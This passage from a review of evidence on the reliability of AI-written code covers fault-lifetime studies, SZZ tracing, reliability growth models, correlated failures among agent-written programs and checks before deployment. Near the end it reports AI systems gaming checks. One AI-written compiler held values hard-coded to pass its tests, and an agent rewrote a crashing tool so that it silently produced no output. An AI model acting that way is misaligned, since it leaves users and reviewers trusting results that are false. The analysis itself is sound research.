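Here h₀(t) is the project's own rate of change, "agent" is 1 for agent code and 0 for human code, and the remaining terms adjust for the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio is e^β₁.

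| Comparison of agent and human lines | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each pull request counts equally | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 |
| Each line counts equally | 0.91 | 0.69–1.20 |
| Same project and same type of task | 0.87 | 0.78–0.99 |
| Allowing for the history of each file | 0.88 | 0.79–0.98 |
| First 14 days only | 1.01 | 0.83–1.23 |
| Days 14 to 90 | 0.85 | 0.72–1.01 |
| After day 90 | 0.65 | 0.53–0.80 |

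Every row except the second gives each pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues explain why this matters with an invented project of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds ten lines that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the human lines but affects only 1% of the human pull requests. Equal weights describe the typical pull request better, but the result loses its statistical significance without them, which is a warning sign.

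The lower rows, which are the most relevant to the pace of discovery, show that people changed agent code less than human code in the later months. We would expect the opposite if agent code held faults that took unusually long to surface. But the projects had merged most of the Copilot and Codex work around June 2025 and most of the human work around April, so the later months of observation fall at different times of year. When Rahman and colleagues compared only pull requests merged into the same project in the same month, the hazard ratio for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Few project-months contained both agent and human pull requests, so this estimate is too imprecise to confirm the difference or rule it out.

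The study handles censoring properly, and the third row of the table accounts for at least the broad differences in task. It is less certain that the agents wrote all the code attributed to them. The researchers inspected a sample of 325 agent pull requests and judged that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them and people had made all the substantive changes in 6%. Most of the rest were mixed. Excluding the pull requests they knew to be human work barely changed the result.

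The opposite mistake, counting AI-written code as human, is harder to correct for because a programmer can paste it in without telling anyone. Suppose 3% of AI changes and 2% of human changes need a fix, so the AI rate is 1.5 times the human rate. If 40% of the changes labeled human came from an AI, that group's rate will be 2.4%, and the AI rate will appear to be only 1.25 times as high. Hidden AI use therefore makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever is better.

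The results also provide little evidence about Claude Code, which accounted for only 31 of the pull requests. Its users usually commit changes directly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show that Claude Code was used.

### Changes that are fixes

People change code for many reasons, so a line that lasts isn't necessarily correct. Rahman and colleagues therefore sorted the later commits by the words in their messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

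These are shares of the changes, not fault rates. They correspond to about 840 fixes to agent code and 1,220 to human code, from similar numbers of pull requests. Those totals aren't a fair comparison either, because much of the human code had been in place longer.

Sorting commits by keyword is also crude, and the researchers didn't check their classification by hand. They did find that searching for parts of words inflates the share of changes to agent code that seem to concern testing or security from 3.9% to 29.7%. This happens because agents often sign their commits with a line beginning "Co-authored-by", which contains "auth", a keyword for security work.

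Rahman and colleagues reason that if agent code lasted only because its faults surfaced late, bug fixes would make up a larger share of changes to agent code than to human code. They found little difference and conclude that they see no sign of faults surfacing late. That doesn't quite follow, because faults that surface after the observation period would lower the share of fixes during it. A better test would be whether the share of fixes rises faster with age in agent code than in human code.

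Other researchers found results less favourable to agent code. Rahman and colleagues cite Xia and Miller, who followed added lines in 182 projects and found no significant difference in how soon people changed agent and human code (hazard ratio 1.11), but more of the changes to agent code were corrections. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a fix followed 3.68% of agent pull requests within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Popescu and colleagues followed code for three weeks and found that human commits survived intact more often, though the effect was small. The studies count different things over different periods, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the disagreement.

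The evidence is mixed on whether people change agent code sooner than human code, and the differences are small. The comparisons all suggest that changes to agent code are slightly more likely to be fixes. This could mean that agent code has more faults, that people find its faults sooner, or that agents work where there is more activity of every kind.

### Busy weeks at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests the last explanation at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

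For each pull request merged after the announcement, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared each person's AI-labelled work with their other work from the same month, adjusting for size. Fixes followed AI-labelled work 5.3 percentage points more often, against a base rate of 45.5%.

That increase is not good evidence of worse code, because developers who had just used AI were doing more work of every kind. The researchers ran the same comparison for new features, which nobody adds because an earlier change was faulty. Features also followed AI-labelled work more often, by 4.8 points on a base of 58.0%. In their model, the two increases differ by 0.3 points after a week and 0.6 after two, both well within the range of chance.

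The 30-day figures from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could have a similar explanation. To find out, somebody would have to count the features that followed those pull requests as well.

Censoring is a minor problem in the company study because nearly every pull request was followed for the same short period, one week. But a week is only long enough to reveal faults that surface almost immediately. The study also misses any fault that a colleague fixed. He and colleagues had no record of which files each pull request touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier change. Nearly half of all pull requests were followed by some fix within a week, so most of those fixes probably concerned something else. Developers may also have kept the riskiest tasks for themselves, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how it applied the label.

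Faults are more likely to reach users at this company than they used to be. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. If it catches fewer faults than people did, some that would once have been found before merging will now be found in use, perhaps months later. A one-week window would miss most of that shift.

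### Tracing a fix back to its cause

A more direct approach starts from the fix. The standard method, SZZ, is named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It searches commit messages for words such as "bug" or "fix", then attributes each fault to the commit that last changed the lines the fix replaced, as the studies of fault lifetimes did.

SZZ can therefore attribute a fault to an agent that only renamed a variable on a line that was already faulty. If a programmer repairs the billing program by inserting a new check for 29 February above the faulty line, basic SZZ has no old line to trace and attributes the fault to nobody. It tends to miss such faults of omission, and the Wisconsin utilities suggest that AI-written code has many of them.

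*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* uses a coarser version on a very large scale. For each bug fix by a person, it checks whether an AI agent wrote the previous commit to the same file. It then divides the share of fixes that follow an agent's commit by agents' share of the project's commits. A ratio below 1 means that agents' commits come just before human bug fixes less often than their share of commits would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The last two are open-source coding tools.

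These ratios could be low even if agents and people wrote equally faulty code. In a project where an agent works only on the website and people work only on the server, every human fix is in a server file whose previous commit was also human. The ratio is then zero, however many faults the website has. The ratio also leaves out fixes made by agents, which are common. In projects that used Claude Code, 55% of its commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with 42% of the human commits. If people ask an agent to repair its own mistakes, those mistakes aren't counted.

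The researchers compared this shortcut with proper line-by-line tracing on 357 fixes, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether a person or an AI was responsible for the fault. That agreement is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seems, because the shortcut attributed the fault to an AI in only 2.0% of the fixes and line-by-line tracing did so in only 1.1%. A method that always attributed the fault to a person would have matched the line-by-line result almost as often.

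The archive the researchers used also lacks between 15% and 46% of the commits from the period after agents arrived, so the commit that appears to come just before a fix often isn't the real one. They call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality. Missing commits have less effect on their count of reverts, in which a project undoes a whole commit. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. In the OpenHands comparison, they reverted 1.4% of the agent's commits and 1.0% of human ones. A revert usually follows a problem that somebody noticed quickly, so these figures also provide little evidence about faults that are discovered slowly.

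### A fall in faults among the newest changes

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how many merged agent and human pull requests in Python projects contained a commit that line-by-line SZZ flagged as introducing a fault. The study divided the time between each project's first and latest agent pull requests into four equal parts and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each part, for a total of 2,275 from each group.

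The share was lower for agents in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and it was very small. Across four tests, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

They also report that the share of agent pull requests with a blamed commit fell clearly between the second and third quarters. They suggest that reviewers were learning to handle agents' work, or that the agents were improving. Either could be true, but people have also had less time to find faults in the newer changes, and the study does not correct for this.

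Time alone can have a large effect. Suppose a project used an agent for the six months before the researchers stopped collecting data in November 2025, and that 40 of every 100 changes in each quarter contain one fault. Suppose also that people find half of the faults within 8.4 months, the median in the kernel's record, and, for simplicity, that each fault has the same chance of being found every month.

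| Quarter | Average age of the changes | Faulty changes per 100 | Faults found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 months | 40 | 14 |
| 2 | 3.75 months | 40 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.25 months | 40 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 40 | 2 |

The known faults fall by more than 80%, although the code is equally faulty throughout. Researchers could correct for this by counting only the faults found within, say, 60 days of each merge and leaving out changes less than 60 days old. Survival analysis would also work and would use more of the data.

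Censoring distorts the comparison between agents and people much less, because the researchers matched pull requests by project and quarter, so faults in both groups had about the same time to be discovered. The difference in tasks is a bigger concern, because the researchers didn't match pull requests by task. The most common task for agents was documentation, which can't make a program crash, followed by updating outside libraries and writing tests.

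SZZ's mistakes also obscure real differences between human and agent code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the tool they used, which found 67% of the commits known to have caused faults. Only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a fault. Suppose it flags 100 human changes, 39 of them correctly, and agents cause a third fewer faults. It would then flag 26 agent changes correctly and, if false alarms were equally common, 61 wrongly. That makes 87 flagged agent changes against 100 human ones, so a one-third difference would look like 13%. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction.

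Finally, the comparison covers only code that maintainers accepted. They rejected 843 of Devin's 1,355 pull requests, but accepted about 85% of people's pull requests in these projects. The comparison is right for someone who uses the finished software, but it would make Devin look better than it should to someone judging code that nobody has reviewed.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Static analysis can also track problems over time, because a tool can check every later version for the same warning. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, analysed the code before and after about 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature, in 6,299 GitHub projects. They attributed a new warning to the AI only if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such warnings, of which 89% were code smells. Of the warnings they then tracked, 22.7%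 were still present in the project's latest version.

That percentage doesn't measure the rate of discovery. It pools commits that range from weeks to more than two years old, so it would change if the researchers repeated the measurement a year later. A warning also counts as gone if somebody deleted the file or rewrote the function for an unrelated reason. The figure covers only AI-authored commits, so it doesn't show how long warnings last in human code. Attribution is stricter here than in most of these studies because each commit is explicitly marked as involving AI, although a person may still have edited the code.

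One of their examples shows why the time to a fix is hard to interpret. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script would stop with an error whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the fault more than three weeks later. A fault that obvious can last that long only if the script rarely runs or nobody acts on the error. The delay reflects how people used the script, and it would have been the same if a person had made the mistake.

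### Why outage surveys are weak evidence

Surveys of managers about whether AI-written code has caused an outage seem closer to what users care about, but they are weaker evidence than the studies above, particularly when the company running the survey sells tools for testing or monitoring code.

The main problem is the lack of a comparison with human-written code. If AI writes three quarters of a company's new code and that code is exactly as reliable as the rest, it will cause three quarters of the outages that come from new code. A manager can therefore truthfully report many AI-related outages even if the AI's code is no worse than the staff's. Asking whether something has ever happened adds another problem, because the share of people answering yes can only grow with time. Managers may also not know who wrote the faulty line, which is often hard to establish even for researchers with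 the full history of a project.

Vendors' measurements of code are more useful than their opinion surveys, but they can have a similar weakness. GitClear, which sells software for analysing programmers' work, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It reported that the share of lines revised or reverted within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread, but many other things changed in those years. Rahman and colleagues compared agent and human code in the same projects, using the same two-week limit. People had changed 8.3% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 9.6% of the human-written lines.

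### A discovery curve for AI-written software

None of these studies fits a reliability growth model to a program that AI mostly wrote. Liu and colleagues mention one such program, a compiler in one of Anthropic's public repositories, where Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. To fit a curve, an engineer would need to know when each fault was found and how much people had used the compiler by then. The commit history records neither reliably. If an agent finds and fixes a fault before committing, the fault never appears in the history. And if few people use the compiler, the curve could be flat even though thousands of faults remain.

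Security advisories, the notices projects publish about their vulnerabilities, would at least supply dates. But they cover only one kind of fault, and their number depends heavily on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities.

The nearest substitute in these studies is the count of bug fixes at He and colleagues' company, where AI went from writing almost no pull requests to writing most of them. Before the announcement, a developer opened about 21 pull requests a month, including three bug fixes. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the level of April 2026 multiplies all pull requests by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. That would be about 38 pull requests a month, including seven or eight fixes, and would raise the share of fixes from 14% to 20%.

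A discovery curve of those fixes would get steeper, which normally means that a program is getting worse. Here it could also mean that agents have made it easier to repair old faults that nobody previously had time for. Part of the rise may also come from labelling, because AI tools write clearer titles and the researchers identified fixes mainly by title. They could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests, compared with 63% of the others.

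He and his colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they can't say whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The age of the repaired lines would help settle this. If most date from before 2025, the company is working through a backlog, but if most are only a few months old, the new code is causing the extra repairs.

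## Which assumptions behind the discovery curve does AI development break?

Reliability growth models assume that people use a program at a steady rate, test it in ways that resemble real use, and change it only to fix faults. Engineers who combine evidence from several programs often also assume that the programs' faults are unrelated. Human developers broke all of these assumptions long before AI wrote any code, and engineers learned to correct for some of the resulting errors. AI makes most of these problems worse and some of the corrections harder to apply.

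### Steady use

In the earlier example of a program with 120 faults, b was 0.05 per week and testers had found about 76 faults after 20 weeks. A second program that also has 120 faults but gets half as much use would have a b of 0.025, and people would have found only 47 faults after 20 weeks. The second program would be riskier to use, even though it looks 38% cleaner by that count. It would still have 73 faults instead of 44, so users would have about 65% more failures per hour of use.

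The blogger fffej compares undiscovered faults to what insurers call "incurred but not reported" claims. A driver who crashes in late December may not report the accident until January, so at year's end the insurer owes money for accidents it hasn't heard about. It can estimate the amount from how long past claims took to be reported.

A software team can make a similar estimate, but only if the delays seen in past releases still apply. If 63% of the faults in past releases were found within 20 weeks, a team that has found 47 faults in that time will estimate a total of about 75 and expect 28 more, but the second program has 73 more.

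fffej predicts that AI will cause this error widely, because people will write much more code without using proportionally more software. Figures from Apple's App Store fit the prediction. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports that the number of new apps in the first quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. According to TechSpot (2026), downloads had risen by only 2% so far that year. That would mean about 45% fewer downloads for each new app. This is only a rough guide to exposure, since many downloads are of older apps and some people never open what they download.

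People never used human-written code at a steady rate either, which is why Wood's forecasts for Tandem improved when time was measured in hours of execution instead of calendar weeks. The same correction would work for the second program, whose 20 calendar weeks amount to ten weeks of normal use.

But total hours are a poor measure when agents keep adding features to a product whose users have no more time to spend on it. Each new feature gets only a small share of the same hours. To correct for that, a team would have to record how much people use each feature.

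An app that few people use also does little harm, because its faults rarely cause failures. The danger comes when someone takes the low fault count as evidence that the app is ready for heavy use.

### Tests that are independent of the author

When a program passes many tests, either it has few faults or the tests are bad at finding them. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define testability as the probability that a test reveals a problem if the program has a fault. This probability depends on the program, on how testers choose the inputs, and on the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result is right.

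Let h be the testability and P the probability, before testing, that the program has no faults. If it passes T independent tests, the probability that it has no faults becomes

P / (P + (1 − h)ᵀ(1 − P))

Bertolino and Strigini show why P matters with an example of 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults. A faulty program has only a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. All 200 fault-free programs pass, but so do about 490 of the faulty ones. A tester could claim "95% confidence" in any program that passes, but only 29% of those programs are free of faults.

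A shared misunderstanding is harder to overcome because it reduces h to zero for some faults. If an AI misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the expected answers, the wrong output will pass the tests every time.

Suppose half of all programs have no faults, and each test has a 1% chance of exposing a faulty one. A program that passes 300 tests then has a 95% chance of being free of faults. If a third of the faulty programs contain only mistakes that the tests share, the tests can't expose those programs, and the figure drops to 73%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it above 75%.

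People also make this mistake when they test their own code. Separate test groups gave some companies a partial remedy, but they lose it if one model writes, tests and audits the code, as happened with the AI-written make.

Fixing faults also lowers testability, because the faults that tests find easily get fixed first. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend changing the tests as this happens. Once an agent has edited its code until every test passes, rerunning those tests can't reveal anything new.

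### Foreseeing faults that nobody has described

Agents could make up for weak tests by thinking of problems that the task description leaves out. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark that measures how often they anticipate such problems. It contains 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a fault that the project's reviewers missed, and the second fixed it, a median of 88 days later.

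One pair comes from the testing tool Pytest. A contributor changed how it recognises virtual environments, the folders that keep one Python project's libraries separate from another's. The new method looked for a standard marker file that environments made with the popular tool conda didn't have, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed libraries as if they belonged to the user's project. The problem was found 23 days later.

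Patel and colleagues gave agents the code from before the first change and a description of the task, with no hint of the later fault. They then ran the original task's tests and the tests from the later fix. Averaged over 11 models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% while also avoiding the fault. So about three quarters of the changes that passed the original tests failed the later ones.

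One task involved a library that checked its data and then called a function supplied by the user. The requested change reversed this order, so the library read the function's output twice, but some outputs can be read only once. All 11 models got this wrong, though the eventual fix was a single line.

Agents avoided 18.5% of the faults that cause an error message but only 12.5% of those that silently produce a wrong result. Users are also likely to take longer to notice the silent faults.

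Three of the models also tried the tasks with extra instructions. The table shows how often they both completed the task and avoided the later fault. The figure in parentheses is the share of tasks they completed.

| Model | Task description only | Told to consider unstated problems | Told to review its own finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% (84.4%) | 31.6% (82.5%) | 24.1% (69.8%) |
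| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% (77.8%) | 32.5% (75.5%) | 35.8% (68.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% (59.9%) | 13.7% (44.8%) | 18.4% (57.1%) |

The instructions usually helped, but they also led agents to make changes that broke the original task. Even in the best result, nearly two thirds of the cases were unfinished or faulty.

Foresight-SWE can't show whether agents are better or worse than people. It contains only faults that people introduced and reviewers missed, so the original human changes would all score zero. A fair comparison would also need faults that agents introduce and people avoid. The results show that an agent's success on the stated task is weak evidence that it avoided faults that would surface months later.

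### A program that stays the same

If a service handles 5,000 sessions a day, engineers need six days, or 30,000 sessions, without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 sessions, by the zero-failure formula. If agents rewrite the code every two days, each version handles only 10,000 sessions. Even if none of them fail, engineers can be 95% confident only that the version fails less than 3 times in 10,000. The service could run for years without a failure, and no version would run long enough for engineers to confirm the lower rate.

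Human teams that release new code every day have the same problem if they follow the strict rule and start counting again after every change.

Discarding the whole record after a small change seems wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021) that small changes rarely ruin a program's reliability. They worked out how much of an old version's record can count toward a new version if an assessor can justify a particular level of confidence that the new one is no worse.

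That confidence depends on the kind of change. Adding an independent monitor that can only shut a system down should leave it failing dangerously in fewer situations, so the assessor can be very confident. The assessor can be less sure about a complete rewrite, because even a better method sometimes produces a bad program. For bug fixes, Salako and colleagues would base the assessor's confidence on how often similar fixes have made a program less reliable.

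In their calculations, a longer record for the old version reduces the testing that the new one needs, but only up to a point, after which the required testing rises again. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs still allow for an excellent old program with a poor replacement, and a very long record makes that combination look more likely.

Frequent rewriting also lets small risks accumulate. If each rewrite by an agent has a 1% chance of making the service less reliable, an assessor could reasonably accept any single rewrite. But a team that rewrites the code every two days makes about 180 rewrites a year, with an 84% chance that at least one makes the service less reliable.

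An old version's record isn't a safe starting point for assessing its replacement, even when the assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor who uses beliefs about the old program as the prior for the new one will be too optimistic after the new one passes its tests.

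A small example shows how this surprising result happens. Suppose an assessor believes the old program has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing on one demand in ten. If the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new program and it passes 100 tests, those tests almost rule out the second possibility. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about one in 3.4 million.

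But a program that fails once in 100 demands is also better than one that fails once in ten, and it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. If the bad possibility is now a program like that, the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 2,600. The new program is better in every case, but its remaining faults are harder to detect. A team whose agents repeatedly remove the obvious faults could make the same error.

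### Unrelated faults in different programs

Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, which runs several programs written by separate teams for the same job and uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in a million times.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures in separately written versions of a program are unrelated. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on the same million tests.

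The programs were individually good, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures were unrelated. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everybody, or testing may have removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones.

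*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The study used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests that followed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest one that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be very large even though a small one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

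Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two other programs can easily outvote it. Voting didn't help with the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the average for groups of three is almost exactly what it would be if all 18 failed on the same 419 tests, so that any group with at least two of them got those tests wrong.

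*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 problems like those in programming contests. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, it found that 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. For extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, the figure was 72%.

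Voting among five programs gave only 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when the same model wrote all five. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or old, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with the others. Some inputs are harder for any programmer, so not all of the overlap in failures comes from how the models work.

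People therefore broke this assumption before AI did. AI increases the number of programs that have the same author. Knight and Leveson needed 27 programmers to get 27 programs, whereas one model may now write code for thousands of companies. If that model tends to mishandle leap years, their billing systems could all fail on 29 February 2028. Until then, each company might be reassured by the others' good records, even though those records would be no evidence that the fault was absent.

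Repeated mistakes within one program would also make a discovery curve's predictions less precise. The Goel-Okumoto example predicts 28 discoveries between weeks 20 and 40, give or take about 10, if people find faults independently. If an agent made each mistake in four places and people always found all four together, the margin would grow to about 20.

Another assumption behind the curve is that faults are accidental, but someone who plants a fault, as the xz attacker did, can put it where tests and ordinary use are unlikely to reveal it.

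### How AI speeds up discovery and repair

Agents are much better at fixing a fault that somebody has described than at avoiding it in the first place. When Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of the later fault, the models repaired 91.2% of the faults on average. The same models had completed the original task and avoided the fault only 19.9% of the time.

This could help projects with a backlog. Patel and colleagues looked at five years of reports for Django, a tool for building websites. Of the bugs its developers fixed, half took no more than 5.3 days from report to fix, but 22% took more than a month, and the median for those was 121 days. If agents cleared these slow cases, the project would come closer to the growth models' assumption that programmers fix every fault as soon as it appears. The agents would still have to wait for somebody to notice the fault,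 and that wait probably accounts for most of the 88 days in a typical Foresight-SWE pair.

AI also makes it easy to write a program several times and compare the results, which can expose a fault even when a majority vote gives the wrong answer. If 18 of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs share a mistake, at least two programs will contain it in about 31% of groups of three, enough to decide the vote, but all three will contain it in only about 5%. In the other groups that contain the mistake, the programs will disagree on an input that triggers it. That disagreement alerts engineers to the problem, though someone still has to work out which answer is right.

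fffej suggests in a footnote that AI could simulate users, which would give rarely used code more exposure. Simulated users are helpful to the extent that they behave like real ones. Another of fffej's footnotes warns about customers in regions that don't use the Gregorian calendar. A simulated user would reveal a fault in handling those dates only if the model thought to try them or had records of what such customers do.

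Searching the code directly doesn't depend on users. If a program gets half its former use, b falls from 0.05 to 0.025 a week, and searches would have to find another 2.5% of the remaining faults each week to make up the difference. The best agent in SWE-sweep found and fixed 4.7% of the known faults in one attempt. One search every two weeks would be almost enough, provided each found 4.7% of the faults that remained.

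Later searches by the same agent would probably find fewer faults, because the ones it can easily find would already be gone. A newer model, or one from another company, might find different ones. But agents can search human-written code just as well, so even if AI restores the old pace of discovery, that isn't a reason to trust AI-written code sooner than human-written code.

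## What evidence should AI-written code show before deployment?

A company releasing new AI-written code has to rely on the evidence it can gather beforehand, and programmers disagree about whether the evidence required should depend on who wrote the code.

### Are the usual checks enough?

Ayende argues in *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* that AI-written code can go through the same automated builds, tests and reviews as other code. These checks exist to create trust in new code, so it matters little whether a person or a machine wrote it. A test that catches a wrong invoice will catch it either way. A separate standard for AI-written code would also be hard to enforce, because often nobody can tell which code AI wrote.

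*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of computing researchers, argues that the usual checks are breaking down because agents produce code faster than people can audit it and tired reviewers trust it too readily. Agents can also write large test suites that run most of the code but confirm the wrong behaviour. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of the proof language Lean, adds in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that an AI can overfit to any fixed set of tests, and reports that an AI-written C compiler contained values hard-coded to pass its test suite. De Moura wants mathematical proof instead.

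Ayende argues that a team shouldn't accept more code than it can understand. Nobody can maintain 30,000 new lines a day, and good architecture keeps each change small enough to review. De Moura replies that careful review isn't enough, since reviewers missed Heartbleed, a serious fault in OpenSSL, for two years. But a person wrote that fault, so it supports asking for better evidence about all code, not just AI-written code.

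The two sides are closer than they seem, because Ayende also rejects having AI supervise AI in critical systems, so the "usual checks" include a person who understands the change. If one model writes the code, the tests and the review, a team can keep all its old checks and still have much less evidence than before. The standard can be the same for everyone, but the team has to ask whether each check could have caught the agent's mistakes. Evidence is independent if it doesn't come from the agent, the tests or the reading of the requirements that produced the code.

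### Tests the agent never saw

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much better AI models detect faults in their own code when they write tests without that code in the conversation. They had five models solve programming exercises and kept wrong solutions that still passed at least half of the reference tests. They then asked the model that had written each solution to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from only the task description.

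Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. The number of tests doesn't explain it either. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its own tests nearly doubled their number, but they still found fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

Even a 25% detection rate is low. If 20 of every 100 changes are faulty, tests that catch a quarter of them leave 15 faulty changes among the 95 that pass, or 16%. The models were mostly small and the faults were chosen to be hard to find, so current models may do better. But a fresh conversation clearly doesn't provide full independence.

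Tests written by people can miss a lot too. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real problems from open-source projects to Claude Opus 4.8, which fixed 425 of them according to hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the developers' own, and found such inputs for 134 of the 425. A few of those differences may be harmless, since a problem report doesn't always specify every detail.

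Hidden tests take more work than ordinary ones because somebody has to write them from the requirements without looking at the code. They also become less reliable if the agent keeps receiving the results. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that badly chosen hidden tests may also reject a sound change.

### Comparison and real workloads

If an older program already does the job, engineers can run it and the new code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The inputs can be live, as in shadow running, or they can be old or invented. The expected answers come from the older program, so they don't depend on the agent's reading of the requirements.

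The comparison will miss mistakes that both programs make and differences that appear only on rare inputs. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes asking three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three gave the obvious answer, which behaves differently from the C function when the input is the largest number C can store. If numbers have 32 bits, that is one input in 4.3 billion, so a comparison on 100,000 random inputs has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including it. Engineers therefore have to add extreme values deliberately.

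A new product has no old program to compare against, so de Moura suggests writing a slow version that is obviously correct and comparing the fast version with that.

An end-to-end test runs the whole system on real work and checks the result outside the program. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) recommends checking against facts that the author of the code can't fake. For a payment service, that means looking at the bank's record of where the money went instead of the program's message that the payment succeeded.

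This may be especially important for AI-written code. *AIRA* (2026) argues that training penalises a visible crash more than a hidden error, so models may learn to write code that carries on and reports success when something has gone wrong. In an example from Trail of Bits, Claude rewrote part of a tool for detecting copied code because the tool had crashed. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool also stopped producing output. The real cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's computer couldn't handle.

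End-to-end tests are slow and take a lot of work to set up, and they cover only the tasks someone chose to run. But a few can reveal a lot, as they did when the researchers in Wisconsin first tried to build real software with the AI-written `make`.

### Fuzzing and planted faults

Fuzzing takes mainly computer time, because nobody has to work out the right answers. But on its own it reveals only crashes and hangs, so it couldn't have revealed the features missing from the utilities that Shafique and colleagues tested. Engineers can make it catch more bugs by adding a rule that must always hold, such as that refunds never exceed the original charge.

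Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect errors. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the tests don't check whether that part of the program is right. The tool repeats this for hundreds or thousands of changes and reports the share that the tests detected.

Whether tests detect faults in the code is a much better guide than how many tests there are. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of these tests only displayed what the program was doing. Such tests raise coverage, but they wouldn't fail if a plus sign in the code were changed to a minus.

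The tests have to run again for each planted fault, so 1,000 faults and a five-minute suite take about 83 hours of computing. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so a person may have to review any changes the tests don't catch.

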